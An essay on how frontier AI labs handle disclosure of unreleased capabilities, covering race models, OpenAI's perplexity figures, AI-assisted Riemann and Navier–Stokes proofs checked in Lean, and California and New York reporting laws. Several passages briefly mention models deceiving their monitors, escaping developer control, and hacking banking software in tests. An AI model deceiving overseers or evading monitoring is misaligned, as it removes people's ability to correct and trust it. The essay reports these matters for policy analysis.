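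Rivals may care more than investors about that one case in seven. A lab that would be ruined if a competitor had secretly made a breakthrough may decide to hurry even though the competitor is probably weak. So silence can speed up a race too, especially when a lab that normally publishes a lot suddenly stops. Flerov guessed from a similar stop in publishing that the Americans were working on a bomb.

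If announcing costs more than 100, the lab with a breakthrough stays silent whatever outsiders believe. At a cost of 90, its choice depends on what they expect. If they expect such a lab to announce, they value a silent lab at 0, so the lab does better by announcing and keeping 10. If they expect it to stay silent, they value a silent lab at 14.3, which is more than the 10 it would keep by announcing. An industry could therefore settle into a habit of either openness or secrecy at the same cost, and a lab that broke the habit alone would lose money.

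### Announcements meant to discourage rivals

Companies sometimes announce a product early so that rivals will hear. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that an early announcement can persuade customers to wait for a new technology instead of buying the one already on sale. In 2001 Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied software that reached the market later than its makers had announced. They concluded that some companies had announced too early on purpose, to discourage competitors from developing similar products.

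Customers may also have waited for Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic said it expected to release a model as strong as Mythos Preview, which gave anyone choosing a supplier a reason to delay signing with a rival. No public evidence shows that Anthropic intended this.

Another frontier lab is harder to discourage than a software company, which might drop its spreadsheet if a much better one is on the way. A lab that has fallen behind in hacking still wants a stronger general-purpose model for writing code and doing research, so it will probably train one.

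An attempt to discourage a rival can also have the opposite effect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

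Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. The claims were false, so the leaders couldn't have done that, but an honest count would have shown the Americans that they weren't behind.

Vague news about unreleased AI models could also give competitors a reason to hurry without showing them how far behind they were. Mills reported that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had shocked researchers, but gave no figure that other labs could use to measure the gap.

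### How knowing a rival's position affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.6 scores 0.8 and beats a more careful team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9, which scores 0.6.

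The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. The model includes a number for "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI. At 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

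They compare three situations. The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas. When the maximum capability is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
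| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but a lab that has tested a model knows something about its own position, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Knowing the rival's capability makes a disaster more likely in the second and fourth rows and less likely in the third, but makes no difference in the first.

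The two columns differ because different teams take the risks in each. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other team is also weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. If both positions are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.25 therefore means a 75% chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and a 50% chance when enmity is 0.5. At the lower enmity, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, so public knowledge can help when teams are less hostile.

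In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same basic set-up, with two states instead of several teams, but allow for luck. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness", or *m*. A state with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). If its lead is 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and 98% when *m* is 20.

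They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win them. The effect of public knowledge also depends on decisiveness. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge reduces the risk when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and increases it above that. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners even when its rival is close. If a tiny lead almost guarantees victory, two states that can see they are level will both drop their precautions.

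Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high when a new version improves on an existing one. Frontier labs mostly improve on their last models, which suggests high decisiveness. But a lab often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, so luck still matters. Nobody has a good way to measure which effect is larger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply the model to history. The United States had not given its satellite programme high priority before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It launched its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. This supports the claim that public evidence of a close rival makes a country hurry. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, but this is weaker evidence because it isn't clear which country would have raced against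 it.

Neither model quite describes an announcement. Both compare a world in which everyone knows everyone's position with one in which nobody knows anyone else's, but a lab that announces a new AI system reveals only its own position. In the models, rivals also gain no capability from what they learn, and the race happens only once. A real announcement may show rivals what to try next, and it may bring in money that strengthens the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave for future research the case in which states choose what to disclose.

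### Rival hacking models in 2026

The announcement of Mythos Preview in April tests some of this. OpenAI reportedly had a similar model almost ready, so the announcement can't have given OpenAI the idea, although it may have made the company hurry. The clearest reaction was Mistral's decision to develop its own model. Mistral was far behind, but it stood to gain even from a weaker model because it could offer it to European banks that had no access to Anthropic's. In a race with a single prize, it would have had little reason to start.

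In November OpenAI also restricted a hacking model and publicised what it could do. PYMNTS reported that the company was offering GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers and that the model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. This count doesn't show whether GPT-6 Cyber is better or worse than Mythos Preview, which helped Mozilla fix 271 Firefox flaws. Those 271 weren't limited to high-severity flaws, and Mozilla had already removed them from the browser months earlier.

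OpenAI may have restricted access because it had the same security concerns as Anthropic, because Anthropic's example made the practice respectable, or because customers now expect it. Whatever the reason, companies that keep their hacking models from the public can still compete for attention over how many flaws the models find.

### OpenAI's training figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives figures for the company's progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Labs usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

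Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a lower number is better. OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training, and reports the logarithm of perplexity. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, we can convert it into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | Model | What OpenAI noticed |
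|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | About 2.2 or fewer | Recent models | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Not named | Answers to longstanding mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Unknown |

Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. He wants labs to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite goal in monitoring AI, such as replacing the present method, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also wants labs to have shared standards for testing more powerful models by the time anyone first uses them, including internally. PYMNTS's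 *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

Rivals learned that pre-training was working again, though not how OpenAI had improved its models. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that progress resumed with GPT-5.3. A lab that had concluded there was little more to gain from pre-training now has a reason to reconsider. It also knows roughly what score OpenAI's model had when the mathematical results began to appear. This is a mild form of the idea hazard Bostrom described, because other labs can see from released models that OpenAI is improving.

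The figures are also less exact than they look. Zvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is partly due to OpenAI's measurement method, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. He also says nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, so small improvements near that score may represent large increases in ability.

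Microsoft followed OpenAI's example and reported a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the score was in "the same ballpark" as that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test sample, with permission, and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Other labs divide text differently, so Suleyman suggested they may need to measure uncertainty per byte of text instead.

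Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that on 15 October Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had privately compared models with OpenAI and now had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If he meant MAI-2 Base, the published statement was more modest than what he told employees. OpenAI's essay therefore mostly confirmed what Microsoft already knew about OpenAI's position, while labs without Microsoft's access learned more from it.

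So far this looks like the beginning of unravelling. OpenAI published an impressive graph, and then Microsoft published a respectable score. On Grossman's reasoning, outsiders should now think less of any lab that stays silent. Zvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and quoted Nathan Calvin's argument that OpenAI's decision to publish proves the information can't be very commercially sensitive.

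Calvin's argument doesn't follow, because disclosure may harm some labs more than others. In the worked example, the moderate lab's willingness to lose 5 doesn't show whether another lab would lose 110. Anthropic may also have a legal reason for silence. Zvi says that it is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law limits what it may say, and that publishing a new figure so soon after selling shares could lead to lawsuits. If investors accept this explanation, they can infer very little from Anthropic's silence until then. The explanation will be less convincing if Anthropic still hasn't published by the spring.

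### When disclosure slows a race

Judging by the models, an announcement is most likely to calm a race when the gap is large and rivals believe what they hear. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, finds that a less capable laggard will hold off on using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The frontier labs are much closer together than that. They overtake one another on public rankings, and Microsoft says its base model is about as good as one of OpenAI's. When two labs are this close, a precise statement of who is ahead will probably make both hurry.

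News that a model is dangerous affects competitors differently from news that it is powerful. The race models assume that every team already knows how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, but in practice labs learn this partly from each other's failures, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July. If a lab announces that its model has deceived its monitors, rivals have a reason to check their own models, and they gain little that would help them build a stronger one. However, the two kinds of news tend to arrive together. OpenAI's first statement about Astra was a warning, but competitors also learned from it how strong the model might be.

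A lab can also offer information as part of a bargain. In the model described in *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Each side can keep to the deal out of self-interest, without an outside authority to enforce it. Pachocki asks for something similar in his essay, but OpenAI published its figures before anyone had promised anything in return. Some lab had to publish first, because labs can't agree on a limit without a common way to measure their progress. But until they agree, rivals have the figures and are not obliged to slow down.

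A limit that worked would cause a further problem. If labs agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, the leader would reach it first and wait while the others caught up. When the limit was lifted, several labs would be level and would know it, which is the most dangerous position in the race models. The pause would still be worthwhile if the labs had used it to make their AI models much easier to monitor, so the safety goal matters more than where the limit is set. Labs could also agree on the next limit before lifting the first, and Pachocki hopes for a series of them.

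Fear of other people's AI makes such agreements harder. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki said in September that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Impressive announcements by competitors strengthen the argument for speed, and so do rumours about their unannounced models.

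The lab in the banking example could consider this when deciding what to publish. Rivals with similar models need to know that a general-purpose model broke into banking software during a test, so they can restrict their own. The lab could withhold the success rate, three attempts out of ten, because rivals don't need it and it would mainly give them a score to beat. It could still share that figure with outside evaluators in confidence.

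## Scientific results from models nobody else can use

A lab can reveal how strong an unreleased model is by publishing something the model produced, even without describing the model itself. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven on the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize list. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the model was more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing five days earlier.

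Rivals notice such results. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge wrote in his November note on the Riemann hypothesis that he had learned from OpenAI's earlier mathematics that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". Bostrom would call this an idea hazard, but it is a mild one, because a theorem rarely helps anyone do harm. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't change how encryption or online banking works, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A lab whose model had designed a dangerous virus would have a much better reason for secrecy.

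In mathematics, labs usually have more ordinary reasons to wait. They may need to check the result, be fair to others working on the same problem, or let an outside event pass. These reasons justify different lengths of silence.

### Checking that a result is correct and new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Erdős problems are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand of them on his website. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marks a problem as open on the site to mean only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing solutions to the ten problems.

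Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the work, conceded that the model had found only existing solutions. He said this was still useful because searching the mathematical literature is hard.

OpenAI had failed to check whether the solutions were new, though their correctness was not in dispute. It could have checked by writing to Bloom, which would have justified a delay of a few days at most. GPT-5 was on public sale, so anybody could repeat the search, but critics could find the mistake without it if they knew which problems OpenAI meant and read the papers.

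Checking whether a new argument is correct can take much longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said it was only 99% sure the proof was correct. In January 2003 Hales began a project to check the proof by computer, and he finished in August 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

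The Riemann proof was enormous, but outsiders checked it by computer in about a day because Alpöge had released it in machine-readable form.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal notation. A large part of the software translates the proof into very simple logical steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel accepts them all, the theorem follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. This is true whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

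A claimed Lean proof can still fail in several ways. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that authors can add their own axioms, including false ones, or skip a proof with the command "sorry". Anyone can detect either by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, which should include only Lean's three standard ones.

It is harder to tell whether the theorem in the code is the one in the announcement. Someone could write down an easy statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, and the kernel would accept the proof. The best protection is to use a statement that somebody else wrote beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users share. The hypothesis is that the zeta function is zero only at the negative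 even integers and at numbers whose real part is one half.

Lean has also had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of its kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

Even a perfect Lean check doesn't show whether anyone had proved the theorem before, so it wouldn't have revealed the Erdős mistake. It also doesn't show who or what found the proof, how many other attempts failed, or whether any human understands it.

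Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines and passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves. Mathematicians still disagreed about whether it answered the original question. The official description of the prize problem accepts a proof that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force, but many mathematicians would rather know what happens when no outside force acts on the fluid.

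### The Riemann proof

Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting, which used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how many were needed. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude developed and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

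He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no conventional paper. In the note, he put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later apologised, said the figure was a joke, and conceded that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

On 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had already set out four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean": is the statement right, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

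On 21 November, one day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that his proof met all four criteria. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their joint statement. The proof used Mathlib's existing version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Several kernels then accepted the file. They checked an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't have affected them.

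The statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised version, which covers a wider family of functions and underlies many other results. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all five theorems that make up the two claims and found that they used only the standard axioms. A second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. This is a limited concern because the kernels, not Claude Code, determine whether the proof passes, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

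On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day.

By early December there was very little doubt that the theorem is true, but nobody could fully explain why. Rubinstein has used three companies' AI tools to help write a 265-page guide that aims to present the argument in traditional terms. So far it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

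Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Many mathematicians share the value behind his complaint. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles for the field, describes proofs as imparting understanding as well as certainty. Alpöge's code provides certainty but very little understanding.

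But if he had waited until he understood the proof, other people could have spent months or years on a problem he had already solved. Now that they have the proof, they can also help explain it. Although Conrad's objection is a good reason not to call the work finished, it is a weak reason to keep it secret.

Outsiders took a day to verify the code, and Anthropic's staff took five days after publication to produce a far shorter version. This suggests the company could reasonably have delayed any announcement by a week or two to check and tidy the code.

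Anthropic had been more patient in August with its result on the zeros of the zeta function. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, examined how Claude's work related to earlier research, while Claude and a third employee produced a Lean version. Anthropic then published a paper as well as the code.

### Fairness to students

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems over two days. In 2025, several AI companies tried their models on the same problems. Harmonic, a start-up that took part, said the organisers had asked the companies they were working with not to publish results until 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony. The aim was to let the students have the attention first.

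OpenAI wasn't one of those companies. On 19 July, the day of the ceremony, its researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had marked the answers for OpenAI. Wei's colleague Noam Brown said he had told one of the organisers about the announcement in advance, and that OpenAI had waited until the ceremony was over, as the organiser asked.

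Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July, after the Olympiad's own markers had graded its model's answers. Hassabis said his company had waited because the organisers had asked it to, and had since received permission to publish.

The two companies' accounts can both be true. The organisers may have made a detailed request to the companies they knew about, and a simpler one to a company that contacted them just before posting. OpenAI could still have asked what the others had agreed to. It announced its result two days before its main rival, and students who had prepared for years shared the news coverage with an AI model.

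The nine-day delay was easy to justify here. Nobody needed the information urgently, the date was fixed, and the delay benefited people other than the companies. The organisers could also set the same waiting period for every lab, so no lab would fall behind the others by waiting. OpenAI's early post shows that such an arrangement can easily fail when one lab hasn't joined it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

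Fairness is harder to arrange between researchers competing for the same result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the prize problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down.

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on closely related questions, showing that solutions to certain fluid equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI said its AI agents had resolved a version of Navier–Stokes with such a force. Alpöge worked on the papers in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic.

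Buckmaster then alleged that Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher from the Erdős episode, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which man is right.

A lab with a strong unreleased model has an unusual advantage over other researchers. Suppose a mathematician mentions over lunch that she has nearly solved a problem and describes the last obstacle. A human rival might need six months to catch up, but the lab could set its model to work that evening. The lab might also have been working on the problem for weeks already, and she would have no way of knowing. She would be safer not discussing the problem with anyone who works at a lab.

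Some mathematicians already take this kind of precaution. Alessandro Masullo had spent nearly twelve years on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using AI. According to Conrad, his doctoral supervisor, Masullo avoided AI partly because he didn't trust the systems with his ideas. A model might later produce a proof that used those ideas without crediting him.

Masullo had expected to publish in about a year, but he released an unfinished draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. He said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". Business Today reported that he warned the rushed draft could contain errors. Conrad thought the draft was credible and had no major gaps, and noted that its approach was completely different from Alpöge's.

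Anthropic couldn't reasonably have kept its proof secret for a year for Masullo's sake, even if it had known about him. Silence would have protected his chance to be first, but everyone else working on the problem would have been wasting their time. A delay of a few weeks would be more reasonable if the lab knows of another team that is close. It could tell the team that it has a result, give them time to write up their own, and agree on a day for both to publish. The lab could record a hash of its proof before the conversation to show afterwards that it hadn't taken anything from them.

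On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, according to The Next Web. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives the number as 719. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The collection included a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which, like the Navier–Stokes problem, is one of the Clay Institute's seven problems.

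OpenAI published everything together, which let researchers in many fields find out at once whether it had overtaken them. This also left other people with a lot of work. If a specialist needed a week to read each manuscript and compare it with earlier research, the whole collection would take one person about fourteen years.

### Waiting for an outside event

Alpöge waited from late on 15 November until 20 November to post his proof, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company ended that day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

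Alpöge mentions the delay in his note but doesn't explain it. According to Hindustan Times, he recalled his message to the chief executive, wrote of "a constraint to respect" and added that Anthropic's leaders agreed with his approach. He called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it would be false. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), following the Associated Press, connects his message to the approaching share listing. That connection comes from the news agency's summary, and Alpöge doesn't name the constraint in his published words.

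Securities law limits what a company may say around a share offering, but the dates alone can't show that this was the reason, or how much of the five days was due to the law rather than to checking. The list of mathematical steps in his note runs to 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), so he was apparently still working on the proof the day after he first believed he had it.

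The five-day delay did no obvious harm to mathematics. Investors who traded on the first day without knowing about the proof have the most reason to complain, but we can't say whether knowing would have changed the price.

An outside event can justify a short delay if it has a fixed date and the result isn't urgent. Waiting for the Olympiad's closing ceremony met both conditions. Outsiders have more reason to be suspicious when the event is the company's own, because the company may have chosen the date and may benefit from the order of announcements. Anthropic could remove much of that suspicion by explaining the constraint once it no longer applied, or at least by saying that a legal duty prevented it from explaining.

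None of this would excuse delaying a warning. If the lab in the banking example finds the two flaws five days before a share listing, it can delay its public statement, but it should still write to the software vendor that night.

### Evidence when nobody else can run the model

When a lab announces that an unreleased model has made a discovery, it claims both that the result is true and that the model found it. A Lean proof can almost completely settle whether the result is true, but it provides little evidence of how much the model contributed.

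Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude's work on the Riemann proof to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge chose the approach, and he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives Claude much of the credit, but he works for Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can give the same model to a less experienced mathematician to see how far she gets.

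The table lists what a reader would want to know about such a claim, with the Riemann proof as an example.

| Question | Useful evidence | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result correct? | The full result, in a form others can check | Lean code, published with the announcement |
| Does it match the announcement? | A statement of the problem written by someone else | Mathlib's existing statement |
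| Is it new? | A literature search and the opinion of specialists | A famous problem that the Clay Institute listed as unsolved |
| Which model produced it? | The model's name and version, and who can use it | Not stated on the day; later reported to be an internal version of Claude |
| How much did people contribute? | A complete record of the work, including the dead ends | Alpöge's own summary and a dated list of steps |
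| How often does the model succeed? | The number of problems tried, and the cost | One success, which can't show a rate |
| Can others get similar results? | Access for independent mathematicians, on problems they choose | Outsiders can check the proof but can't use the model |

The first three rows are the minimum. A lab that can't yet provide them should describe its finding as unconfirmed or say nothing. A lab can nearly always provide the fourth without losing anything but secrecy, and it has little reason to withhold the model's name when the announcement already reveals that the model exists.

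The later rows matter most for judging how capable the model is. A model that solved ten of the twenty problems it tried is very different from one that solved ten of ten thousand, but their labs could publish the same ten proofs. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts make it hard to dismiss the Navier–Stokes result as a fluke, but readers can't calculate a success rate without also knowing how many problems the model failed to solve.

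The Olympiad problems were much easier mathematics, but in one way the results were better evidence. Other people had chosen the six new problems, so a lab couldn't pick only those its model could solve. Five out of six is therefore a real success rate, though a rough one. But the organisers said they couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

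Google DeepMind partly filled that gap in August 2025 by giving a small group of mathematicians access to its Olympiad model. OpenAI said it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A lab in OpenAI's position could let a few independent mathematicians test the model on twenty problems of their own and publish the score. The mathematicians would need permission to publish even a bad score, but the lab wouldn't have to tell them how it trained the model.

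Even with good evidence about one model, outsiders may know little about the next. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described Anthropic's August result as a major advance on the distribution of prime numbers but said neither humans nor AI had made any progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself. About three months later, Alpöge messaged his chief executive.

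## What labs must tell regulators and investors, and what has been proposed

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't require a lab to tell the public about a new capability when its staff discover it. The lab must publish safety information once it releases the model. Until then, it reports mainly to officials, who keep the reports confidential. Labs must also report serious accidents quickly, but that requirement doesn't cover a model breaking into a test copy of banking software.

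Investors have different protections. US securities law lets a company keep most discoveries to itself but penalises misleading statements.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

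A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it manages the risks of using models internally. If a lab promises in its framework to restrict any model above a certain level of hacking ability, the state can fine it for breaking that promise.

Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. Only officials who need to know may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have told the public more, and in August 2025 Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* still listed "Internal use assessment publication"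 among the bill's requirements. In the final text, the California Legislature justified confidentiality by saying that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The law might not cover the banking case, because if criminals directed the model at every step of a raid on a bank, the lab could argue that humans were overseeing it.

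Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophe, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. None of these categories includes a new capability.

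SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a lab knew that its unreleased model could attack many banks on its own, it could decline to comment, but it would take a legal risk by publicly denying the capability.

A lab must publish a report by the time it "deploys" a model, which means letting outsiders use it. In the report, which can be a system card, the lab must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count as deployment, so a lab can let outsiders test a model for months without publishing anything. It may be hard to tell whether access counts as deployment when the testers are customers, as some were in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

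The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would matter more than the fine to a company that investors value at $1.75 trillion.

Quarterly summaries can easily arrive too late to give officials advance notice. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If a summary is equally likely to fall due on any day of a 91-day quarter, there was about a 54% chance that none would fall due in those 42 days and the public would hear first.

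### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law in many respects. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and ban on false statements as California's law, and requires the same kind of quarterly summary.

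Some of the differences matter for unreleased models. A developer has 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. It needs officials' agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million.

New York's officials may also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, whereas the equivalent clause in SB 53 mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. The office that receives the summaries is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. If a summary described a model that could break into banking software, the department would already know which banks to contact.

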